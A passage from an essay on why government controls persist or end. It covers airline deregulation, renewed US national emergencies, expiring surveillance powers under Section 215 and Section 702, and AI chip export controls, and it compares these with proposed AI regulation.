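*M*ₚ is the direct change in support when the fare rises by a dollar, and it is negative. *M*_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of industry profit, and *π′(p)* is the profit added when the fare rises by a dollar. *π′(p)* is zero at the fare that maximizes the airlines' profit. Raising the fare the last step to that level would win the politician almost nothing from the airlines and would still annoy passengers, so he stops below it. In the example above, the airlines might prefer a surcharge of $40 and get $20.

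Peltzman's version explains why regulators rarely give everything to one side. The Board gave profitable routes to airlines as a reward for also serving little-used ones, which pleased the towns on those routes. Peltzman's version also explains how a control can lose support. If inflation makes passengers care more about fares, or if airlines lose their profits by flying empty seats and so have less to defend, politicians do better by allowing more competition. Stigler's version has more trouble explaining this. But a theory that fits both protection and repeal did not predict, in 1971 or 1976, that the airline controls were about to end.

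### How the Board lost its powers

Critics had been suggesting major changes since at least 1951, with little effect. Early in 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy took up the subject, after the Board issued guidelines that would have ended cheap charter flights across the Atlantic. Kennedy's *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (1976) describes ten days of public hearings with 72 witnesses. In October 1975 President Ford sent Congress a reform bill.

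Most of the beneficiaries opposed deregulation. Levine observed in 1976 that few firms in aviation or finance supported Ford's bill and that perhaps none wanted complete deregulation. The magazine Regulation (1977) listed most major regulated airlines, their financial advisers and the unions as opponents. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of effort to keep a control, but the effort failed.

One reason is that the Board changed sides. Its chairman, John Robson, approved discount fares and more charter flights in 1976. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the standard work on regulation, succeeded him in 1977 and went much further. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, a lecture published soon after he left the Board, Kahn (1979) agreed with Stigler that regulated monopoly offers an "irresistible opportunity" to use prices to redistribute income. Presidents had chosen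 both men, so the incumbent airlines' influence over the Board depended on who was president.

The airlines also split. United, the largest, publicly supported reform in 1977 because the Board tended to award the best new routes to weaker airlines, which left United little to gain from regulation. Once the Board began letting competitors in, the other airlines had less protection to defend and more reason to want the freedom to set fares and choose routes. Reform had also become popular with politicians who agreed on little else. Kennedy could promote it to consumers and Republicans to supporters of free markets, and high inflation gave everyone a reason to want lower fares. The Senate passed its bill by 83 votes to 9, and the House passed its own by 363 to 8.

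President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. A new applicant still had to be fit, willing and able but no longer had to show a public need for its service, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The Civil Aeronautics Board's power over routes and fares ended by January 1983, and the Board closed at the start of 1985.

Borenstein and Rose do not think anyone has fully explained why Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. The hearings, Kahn's reforms and the California fares all played a part, but Congress loosened controls on trucking, natural gas and banking at about the same time, which suggests wider causes. With so few cases, the causes are hard to separate.

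The outcome shows that captured controls can end, but the airlines kept their protection for forty years, and critics had been proposing major changes for 27 of them. Some benefits also survived. Congress promised small towns ten more years of air service, with subsidies if necessary, and that programme, which had a clear set of recipients, outlived the Board and is still running.

After the government stopped restricting entry, many new airlines started, and two of the ten trunk airlines, Braniff and Eastern, eventually collapsed. But the three largest American airlines in 2026, American, Delta and United, all received their first certificates under the grandfather clause in 1939. The American Prospect (1992) gives one reason. World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 per cent less than American or United, but it still failed because the big airlines had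 networks of connecting flights and could cut fares selectively against newcomers. Opening entry does not remove the advantages that firms built up while it was closed, or those that come from size.

The gain to passengers is also harder to measure than enthusiasts claim. Fares after inflation fell by 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after. Borenstein and Rose find that fares in 2011 were 26 per cent lower than the Board's old formula would have allowed, saving passengers about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes planes 55 per cent full, and the saving disappears if it is adjusted for the much fuller planes of 2011. That adjustment is fair only if planes would have filled up without deregulation, which the California evidence gives some reason to doubt.

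### The comparison with AI

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson cites the Board's forty years without a new trunk airline as a warning about Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development. He argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit while a start-up cannot, and notes that Amodei wants government to mediate talks among competitors for antitrust reasons.

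The airline case fits the second point best. The Board gave airlines immunity from antitrust law for agreements to limit capacity and pool revenue. An agreement among the leading AI companies to slow down would also be a limit on output negotiated by rivals with official approval, whatever its purpose. Leading AI companies are also among those asking for the rules, as the airlines were in 1938.

The comparison is weaker for audits and safety tests. The Board asked whether the public needed another airline and counted harm to existing ones as a reason to refuse. An evaluator would ask whether a model is dangerous, which is closer to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and oversees airline safety. Congress left safety regulation in place in 1978, and that regulation did not stop new airlines from starting. The airline record would be a much better guide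 to an AI licensing law that made applicants prove a need for their product, let established companies contest each application, or required the licensing body to promote the industry.

AI markets are also harder to close than airline markets. A route between two American cities lies wholly within American jurisdiction, but models trained abroad and open-weight models can compete with licensed ones. Erickson himself says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A licensing law could try to restrict foreign and open-weight models too. Critics would then have an outside comparison like the one Levine found in California only if some of those models escaped the law.

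## National emergencies that are renewed every year

In 1972 the US Senate set up a committee to study how to end the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. The senators knew of no other emergency still in force, but their staff soon found three more. Like Truman's, they had no expiry date. Roosevelt had declared one in the banking panic of March 1933, and Nixon had declared one over a postal strike in 1970 and another over currency and trade in 1971.

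A declared emergency activates powers that Congress has scattered across federal law. To find them, staff of the Senate Special Committee on Termination of National Emergency searched computer tapes of the law for words such as "invasion" and "national defense". The committee's *Emergency powers statutes* (1973) covered 470 provisions. The committee, later renamed, had been pressing for a new law for three years when its final report argued that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule (Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers, 1976). Presidents also kept using old declarations. In January 1968, for example, President Johnson relied on Truman's emergency to limit American investment abroad.

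Johnson acted under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Roosevelt had used the act to close the banks in 1933, although the relevant provision then covered only wartime. Three days later, Congress approved the closure and extended the provision to any national emergency a president declared. Roosevelt used it in 1941 to limit consumer credit. Later presidents relied on Truman's emergency to use it for trade embargoes on China, North Korea and Cuba. When importers sued over Nixon's August 1971 import surcharge, government lawyers defended the surcharge under the same provision, and an appeals court agreed in 1975.

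Congress replaced this arrangement in two steps. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 cancelled, with two years' notice, most of the powers that depended on the four old emergencies, and set rules for new ones. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 limited the 1917 act to wartime and gave presidents a narrower substitute for peacetime. To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Senator Bernie Sanders has called artificial intelligence a national emergency, but that has no legal force unless a president declares one.

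Even in this reform, Congress let existing uses of the 1917 act continue if the president extended them every year, and presidents have kept extending the embargo on Cuba.

### How an emergency ends

Under the 1976 act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal and sends it to Congress within the ninety days before that date. The president, who holds the emergency powers, therefore decides whether this sunset clause takes effect, and may also end an emergency at any time.

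The act gave Congress two checks on emergencies. Each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider voting on whether to end the emergency, but the act does not require a vote, and neither house held one until 2019. Congress could also originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions this way, because the Constitution requires measures with legal force to go to the president for signature or veto. Two years later Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going.

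Congress first made real use of the procedure after President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019 so that he could spend military construction money on a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans voting in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him won 248 votes, 38 short of two-thirds. He vetoed a second resolution that autumn, and Congress again failed to override him. President Biden terminated the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned in 2025. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by resolution in April 2023, but Biden, who signed the resolution, had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

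Justice Neil Gorsuch described the difficulty as "a one-way ratchet" that moves power to the executive, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sounds skeptical of broad Trump tariff powers* (2025). His point supplies the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing from ratchet arguments, since Congress can hand over a power by simple majority when the president wants it but usually needs two-thirds to take it back. Under the 1976 act as written, a majority could have ended an emergency, but *Chadha* removed that option. The ratchet still does not fully explain why emergencies last, because the president has to renew each one every year, and a new president could let his predecessor's emergencies lapse without anyone's approval.

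### The Iran emergency

Carter's emergency over Iran was the first under IEEPA and is the oldest still running. Under the agreements of 19 January 1981 that freed the hostages, the United States returned much of the frozen property, and a tribunal in The Hague took over many of the claims that American companies had brought against Iran. To carry out the agreements, the president had to suspend lawsuits in American courts. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Supreme Court found nothing in IEEPA's text that authorised this but upheld it, reasoning that Congress had accepted broad presidential action in such matters (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

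Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran 46 times. In his notice of 5 November 2025, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), Trump renewed it because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the 1981 agreements were still being carried out. Biden had given the same reason in the same words a year earlier, as Iran Watch's *Notice to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024) shows. The 2025 notice extended the emergency until at least 14 November 2026, its 47th anniversary.

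The emergency now has less effect than its age suggests. The wider sanctions on Iranian oil and trade grew out of a separate emergency that President Clinton declared in March 1995, and Trump (2026) distinguished the two when he renewed the later one. Those sanctions continued even when the 1995 emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, it lapsed because the Obama administration had renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next notice came out only in March 2018.

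### How long emergencies usually last

The Brennan Center's list, updated to 24 June 2026, contains at least 89 national emergency declarations since November 1979. Of the first 89, 34 had ended and four more seem to have lapsed without anyone formally ending them. Presidents had renewed 44 within the previous year. The other seven are mostly recent orders, some of which extend an older emergency. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) at the Congressional Research Service counted 40 emergencies in force in April 2022, 37 of which cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

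The 44 renewed emergencies had a median age of nearly twelve years, and 12 of them were more than twenty years old. The 34 that had ended had lasted a median of about four and a half years. Neither median shows how long emergencies typically last, because the first covers only those still in force and the second only those that had ended. A fairer measure is the share of all emergencies declared in a given period that lasted at least ten years.

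| Declared | Number | Lasted ten years or more | Still in force, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1999 | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| 2000 to 2009 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| 2010 to June 2016 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

These counts come from the dates on the Brennan Center's list. They suggest that emergencies have become much harder to end, but part of the change comes from how declarations are counted. Of the 28 early declarations, five were stopgaps for export controls, and presidents soon replaced four others with new orders on the same subject. Of the other 19, 11 lasted ten years, still a lower rate than for later declarations.

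Emergencies aimed at a particular government often ended when that government changed. The ones over Nicaragua and Panama ended in 1990, the one over Haiti in 1994, and the first of two over Syria in June 2025, seven weeks after Trump renewed it. Emergencies about terrorism, drug trafficking or hacking, which have no such clear end point, have ended only when a president merged one into another.

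An emergency of this second kind can also be used for new purposes. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. Biden used it to propose that cloud-computing companies report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but has renewed the hacking emergency, so a later president could try something similar without declaring a new one.

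### Export licensing without an export law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences for exports with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and some chemicals. Congress gave the act an expiry date so that it would have to review the system. When the date passed without agreement on a new law, the licensing rules were in danger of losing their legal basis, and President Reagan declared a national emergency to keep them in force. Presidents did this six times between 1983 and 2001. (President Ford had done much the same in 1976 under the Trading with the Enemy Act.)

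The first two of these emergencies lasted two months and fifteen months. Congress then took much longer to renew the export law, which was in force for only about nine months between August 1994 and August 2018, in 2000 and 2001. For the rest of that time, companies applied to the same officials for the same licences, under rules that depended on a declared emergency. President George W. Bush issued the last declaration on 17 August 2001. He identified the threat as the access that foreigners would have to American technology now that the act had expired. The danger was real, but Congress could have removed it by passing a bill.

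Congress nearly passed a new export law in 2001. The Senate voted 85 to 14 for it that September, with support from the Bush administration and many exporters. Members of the House who thought it too lax wanted tighter controls, and the two houses never agreed. Both sides could accept the emergency because it preserved a licensing system that neither wanted to lose. An expiry date is supposed to force a decision by giving inaction bad consequences. The emergency power removed most of those consequences, so the date did not force Congress to decide.

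The emergency arrangement was worse for the Commerce Department than a proper statute, even though the department kept its licensing role. Fines under IEEPA were at first much lower than under the lapsed act, and the department's enforcement agents lost some of their police powers. Officials repeatedly asked Congress for a new law. Congress raised the fines in 2007 but left the licensing system dependent on emergency powers for another eleven years.

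The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 finally gave the system a permanent basis. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, as concern grew about Chinese access to American technology. Commerce's brief order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was an export control.

Even then the 2001 emergency did not end. The new law kept three sections of the old act, which provide for sanctions over the spread of missiles and chemical or biological weapons, among other things, and directed the president to carry them out under IEEPA. The official notice for 2021 gives this as the reason the emergency "must continue in effect" (quoted in Visual Compliance, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2021). Congress published a further continuation in August 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With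 Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2026).

This case supports the claim that emergency powers persist, but it is a poor example of Higgs's ratchet. The United States already required export licences before any of these emergencies, so the declarations only continued an existing control. When Congress made the system permanent, it restored the kind of law it had let lapse.

### Why presidents keep renewing

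The best-documented corporate lobbying has opposed sanctions, which suggests that industry is not behind the renewals. Clinton's first order on Iranian oil, in March 1995, forced the American company Conoco out of a contract it had just made to develop Iranian fields, and the French company Total took the work instead. In 1997 more than 600 companies and trade groups formed a coalition, USA*Engage, to argue against sanctions that the United States imposed alone. They won some exemptions but did not stop the yearly renewals.

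Some people gain when an emergency continues. A 2002 law lets victims of terrorism who have won court judgments collect from frozen assets, so they have an interest in the assets staying frozen. Lawyers and consultants earn fees by helping companies comply. Sanctions on foreign suppliers can also help American producers. The clearest test of whether producers' interests keep an emergency going is the one Trump declared in September 2020 over imported minerals, whose title included "Supporting the Domestic Mining and Processing Industries". American mining and processing companies stood to gain from it, yet the Brennan Center found no sign that it was ever renewed.

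The ease of renewal explains more. A renewal needs no hearing, vote or fresh evidence, and a president can reuse last year's text. In 2014 President Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency that protected Iraqi property from lawsuits, but he left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Ending an emergency invites criticism. A president who let the Iran emergency lapse would gain almost nothing at home, and opponents could accuse him of rewarding Iran.

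Presidents also have a reason to keep sanctions for use in bargaining. An offer to lift them is worth more if the other government believes they will otherwise stay. This explanation fits the emergencies that ended after a change of government, but not the Iraq renewal, which inertia explains better. Capture seems the weakest of the three explanations, though the evidence against it is incomplete. Renewals involve no hearings, so a company that privately urged an official to renew an emergency would leave little trace.

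### The tariff ruling

Until 2025 no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. That February Trump announced tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and in April he announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on almost every trading partner over the trade deficit. He based both sets of tariffs on declared emergencies. Two small businesses brought one lawsuit, and five small businesses and twelve states brought another. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but let them stay in force during the appeals.

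On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. He also noted that IEEPA lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the act unconstitutional. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Congress passed IEEPA two years after the appeals court upheld Nixon's surcharge under nearly the same words, and would have understood them to cover tariffs. The majority thought one ruling by a specialised court was not enough to settle what the words meant.

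Roberts and two other justices also said the Court should expect clear wording before finding that Congress has given away a power of great economic importance, even in an emergency statute. Three justices in the majority thought this unnecessary, so this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts.

The plaintiffs took about a year to stop a president's use of emergency powers, which majorities in both houses of Congress had failed to do over the border in 2019. But they ended only the tariffs. The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency, and on 24 March 2026, a month after losing, Trump renewed the declaration for another year. The ruling also left in place the president's powers to block transactions and prohibit exports, the IEEPA powers that a president would be most likely to use to keep an American AI model out of foreign hands.

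## Surveillance powers with expiry dates after September 2001

A president can renew a national emergency alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put a stronger expiry date on some new surveillance powers, which would end unless both houses passed another law. Two of these powers caused most of the later argument. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect records of Americans' phone calls, lapsed in March 2020. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers the communications of foreigners abroad, lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continued.

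### Section 215 and the phone records

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. Others were permanent from the start, including one that lets agents search a home and tell the owner later. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent. It kept expiry dates only for Section 215 and for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone.

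Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA court, a secret court that Congress had created in 1978, to make any business hand over records for a terrorism or espionage investigation. Earlier law had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms. In May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that practically all American phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations because terrorists' calls were among them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and now helps test AI models, then collected the records daily under Section 215. The records listed numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone.

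Congress extended Section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. The public did not know that the NSA was using it to collect phone records, and many members of Congress may not have known either. The executive branch had written a classified explanation for members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the 2011 version on to the rest of the House. Congress could not debate in public what it had been renewing until June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order requiring Verizon to hand over phone records.

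The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the classified record. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably led investigators to only one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego man who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that the programme was unlawful.

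Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so supporters of the programme needed Congress to act to keep it. That May, an appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The provision lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could now obtain only the records of particular suspects, their contacts and their contacts' contacts.

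The replacement worked badly. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the new system because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board later found that the system cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

The agency stopped this programme, so it was not trying to keep every programme it had. Even so, when the director of national intelligence told Congress about the suspension in August 2019, he asked it to make the legal authority permanent in case it became useful later. Keeping the unused power would have taken almost no money or staff time, unlike running the programme.

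In 2020 both houses passed bills that would have ended the phone-records programme and renewed the rest of Section 215, but the versions differed. President Trump threatened a veto, and the houses never agreed on a final text. The power had lapsed on 15 March, except for investigations already under way. Because the law made expiry the default, it stayed lapsed even though both houses had voted to keep most of it.

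### Section 702

After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration also intercepted international communications without the court order that FISA required for each target. *The New York Times* exposed this in 2005. Bush then sought the FISA court's approval, but in 2007 the court insisted on approving each target itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that the administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a law set to expire after 180 days.

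Under its successor, Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence each year send the FISA court their procedures for choosing targets and handling what they collect. If the court approves, agencies can order American phone and internet companies to help them for up to a year, without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The main dispute is over the FBI's power to search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant.

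| Law | Expiry date it set | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act, August 2007 | February 2008 | Collection without an order for each target |
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | December 2012 | Section 702 and yearly court approval |
| Renewal of December 2012 | December 2017 | None |
| Renewal of January 2018 | December 2023 | Limits on FBI searches |
| Defence bill of December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
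| Renewal of April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | New checks on the FBI, but wider powers to collect |
| Two extensions of April 2026 | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | None |

Almost every important change to Section 702 has come with a renewal, which is evidence that expiry dates do some good. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* counts 56 changes in 2024. For example, FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans. But in the same renewal, Congress enlarged the power by adding drug trafficking to the subjects agencies may investigate and extending the duty to help with surveillance to many businesses with access to communications equipment. The privacy advocate Goitein (2026) told Congress that the extended duty covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

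In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by ten days while it tried to agree on a renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, but the Senate declined to take it up, and the next day Congress passed a second, longer extension (The Washington Times, 2026). A deal seemed possible until early June, when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the president's choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Two years earlier 147 House Democrats had voted for renewal, according to a fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The expiry date gave Congress leverage over the president, which it used mainly in a dispute about an appointment. Section 702 expired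 on 12 June, which EPIC (2026), a privacy group, called its first lapse since 2008.

Collection continued because the court had approved new procedures in March, and the law allows existing approvals to run their full term, in this case until 17 March 2027. That provision was meant to avoid a sudden stop, but it has in effect postponed the deadline by nine months. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* relays testimony by the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected.

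The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a further safeguard sought by two Senate committee chairmen. In June they urged the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Presidents kept export licensing in force in a similar way. Without an executive order on surveillance, agencies would generally have to ask the court for an individual order for each target after March, and show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

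In November 2026 supporters tried to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and they were still finishing the bill in early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### How agencies argue for renewal

Agencies know much more than Congress or the public about what their programmes achieve. In 2013 the NSA's director said that the phone records and Section 702 together had helped to stop or investigate 54 terrorist plots or other cases. The oversight board later found that the phone records had contributed little. The government now says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure reflects heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much of the same information the agencies could get with individual orders. In July 2014 the same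 board found that Section 702 had helped to uncover terrorist plots and identify unknown suspects, so the case for renewing it has independent support that the phone programme never had.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the 2024 reforms worked. By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, cites press reports that the FISA court, in an unpublished ruling, criticised agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If those reports are right, the FBI's count is too low. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government had still not published the ruling in late September, almost two weeks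 after a legal deadline.

The expiry date gives supporters a second argument. As it approaches, they can present members with one bill and a choice between renewing the power and losing it. Attaching the renewal to the defence bill makes it harder still to refuse, because members who want a warrant rule would have to vote against the whole bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected to this plan in a letter of 12 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Reformers use deadlines too. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant rule for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

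Supporters can also try to get a power renewed before a less friendly Congress takes over. Democrats won both houses in November and were due to take control in January. The attorney general, the intelligence director and the head of the CIA asked for a renewal before then. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains that the new Congress would probably want a stronger warrant rule. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, advised Republicans to act quickly because next year's version would be "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

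The agencies' most powerful argument may be about blame. The three officials warned that delay would put Americans at home and troops abroad at risk. If an attack follows a lapse, voters may blame the members who allowed it, whether or not the surveillance would have helped. A member who renews a useless power runs little risk, since hardly anyone will find out it was useless. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, made a careful version of this argument in June. He denied that the lapse was "a horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove. By that standard, Congress would never let a security power expire. Still, members did let Section 215 lapse in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026.

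The agencies' wish to keep Section 702 is not enough to show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the programme appears to serve the public. Their resistance to warrants is a more likely case of capture. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, argued that warrants were impractical because agents usually search for Americans early in an investigation, before they have the evidence a court would require. Critics think this is exactly when a judge should check them. Trump and his FBI director, Kash Patel, called for major changes to Section 702 during the 2024 campaign but opposed them in office. Secret evidence may have changed their minds, or they may favour the power because they now hold it.

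### The companies that had to help

Section 702 has always required companies to help with surveillance. Yahoo refused to comply with an order under the 2007 law, and the FISA court ruled against it in April 2008. When Yahoo kept refusing pending an appeal, the government sought a fine of $250,000 a day. That penalty still applies in 2026. Clayton argued that Congress should act soon so that companies do not start refusing orders, but the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant rule, dismissed the threat of long litigation as "a red herring".

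Companies also received money and legal protection. The government has to pay them for their help, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the NSA was spending $278 million that year on access to telephone companies' networks. About forty lawsuits accused AT&T, Verizon and others of illegally helping the Bush programme before 2007. The phone companies lobbied for immunity, and the 2008 law that created Section 702 gave it to them with no expiry date, although Section 702 itself had one.

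After Snowden's leaks, foreign customers wondered whether American services were safe to use, which gave some companies more reason to object. In December 2013 Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and four others formed a coalition to limit surveillance, and it supported the USA Freedom Act. AT&T and Verizon did not join. The airlines had defended their licences, but surveillance orders gave the companies no protection from new competitors. The companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and keep customers' trust, and they mostly left the agencies to defend the powers.

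### When an expiry date leads to a real review

When a law has an expiry date, its supporters must win another vote each time it is due to lapse. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws suit new and poorly understood risks because legislators can decide later with better information. That benefit depends on legislators getting the information, which they did not in the early renewals of Section 215.

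Scholars of counterterrorism laws are less hopeful about expiry dates. John Finn, in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), doubted that they reliably produce the serious debate their supporters promise. John Ip, in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), was more willing to defend them as a check that sometimes works.

Britain kept temporary terrorism powers for years, while Canada let two of its own expire. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days. Successive versions lasted until 2001, when a permanent law replaced them. Parliament also renewed control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects without a trial, every year from 2006 to 2011. It could approve or reject each renewal but not amend it, so members could not vote for a milder law.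 In 2007, the Canadian House of Commons refused to renew two powers to question and detain people in terrorism cases. The government had no majority, and the Liberals, who had passed the original law while in office, voted against renewal. Canada's Parliament restored the powers in 2013.

Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), found that expiry dates had done little to secure effective scrutiny in Australia. In 2003 the Australian Parliament let the domestic intelligence agency question and detain people who were not suspects but might have information about terrorism, and set the power to expire after three years. A parliamentary committee reviewed it before it expired and recommended extending it for about five years, but the government obtained ten. The agency never used the power to detain, and Parliament extended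 it several more times before abolishing it in 2020.

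## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

The American controls on AI chips have no expiry date, unlike the post-2001 surveillance powers that Congress had to keep voting to renew. They rest on a permanent 2018 export law and stay in force until the Commerce Department changes them. Between 2022 and 2026 the department tightened and loosened them several times, while large American companies lobbied on opposing sides. The case is better evidence of who wants such controls and how much influence they have than of whether controls outlast an emergency. It cannot show a control outlasting its emergency because officials justify these controls by China's growing military strength, which has no obvious end.

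### From China to the whole world

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It wanted to keep this technology from helping China modernise its armed forces. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections.

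In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit and added one on performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. Buyers could no longer get round the rule by using larger numbers of smaller chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that officials would by default refuse any licence for China, and that the rule also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The department tightened the controls again in December 2024.

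In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule exempted 18 allies and capped sales to most other countries. Companies that wanted a single authorisation to build data centres worldwide would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the controls on China in place.

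### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia has fought the controls, which reduce its sales. It called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that without Chinese customers the company could lose its lead to Huawei, China's top maker of AI chips. In early 2025 China accounted for 12.5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has asked for stricter controls. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called export controls essential for national security and economic prosperity, and urged the government to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, which the government abandoned two weeks later.

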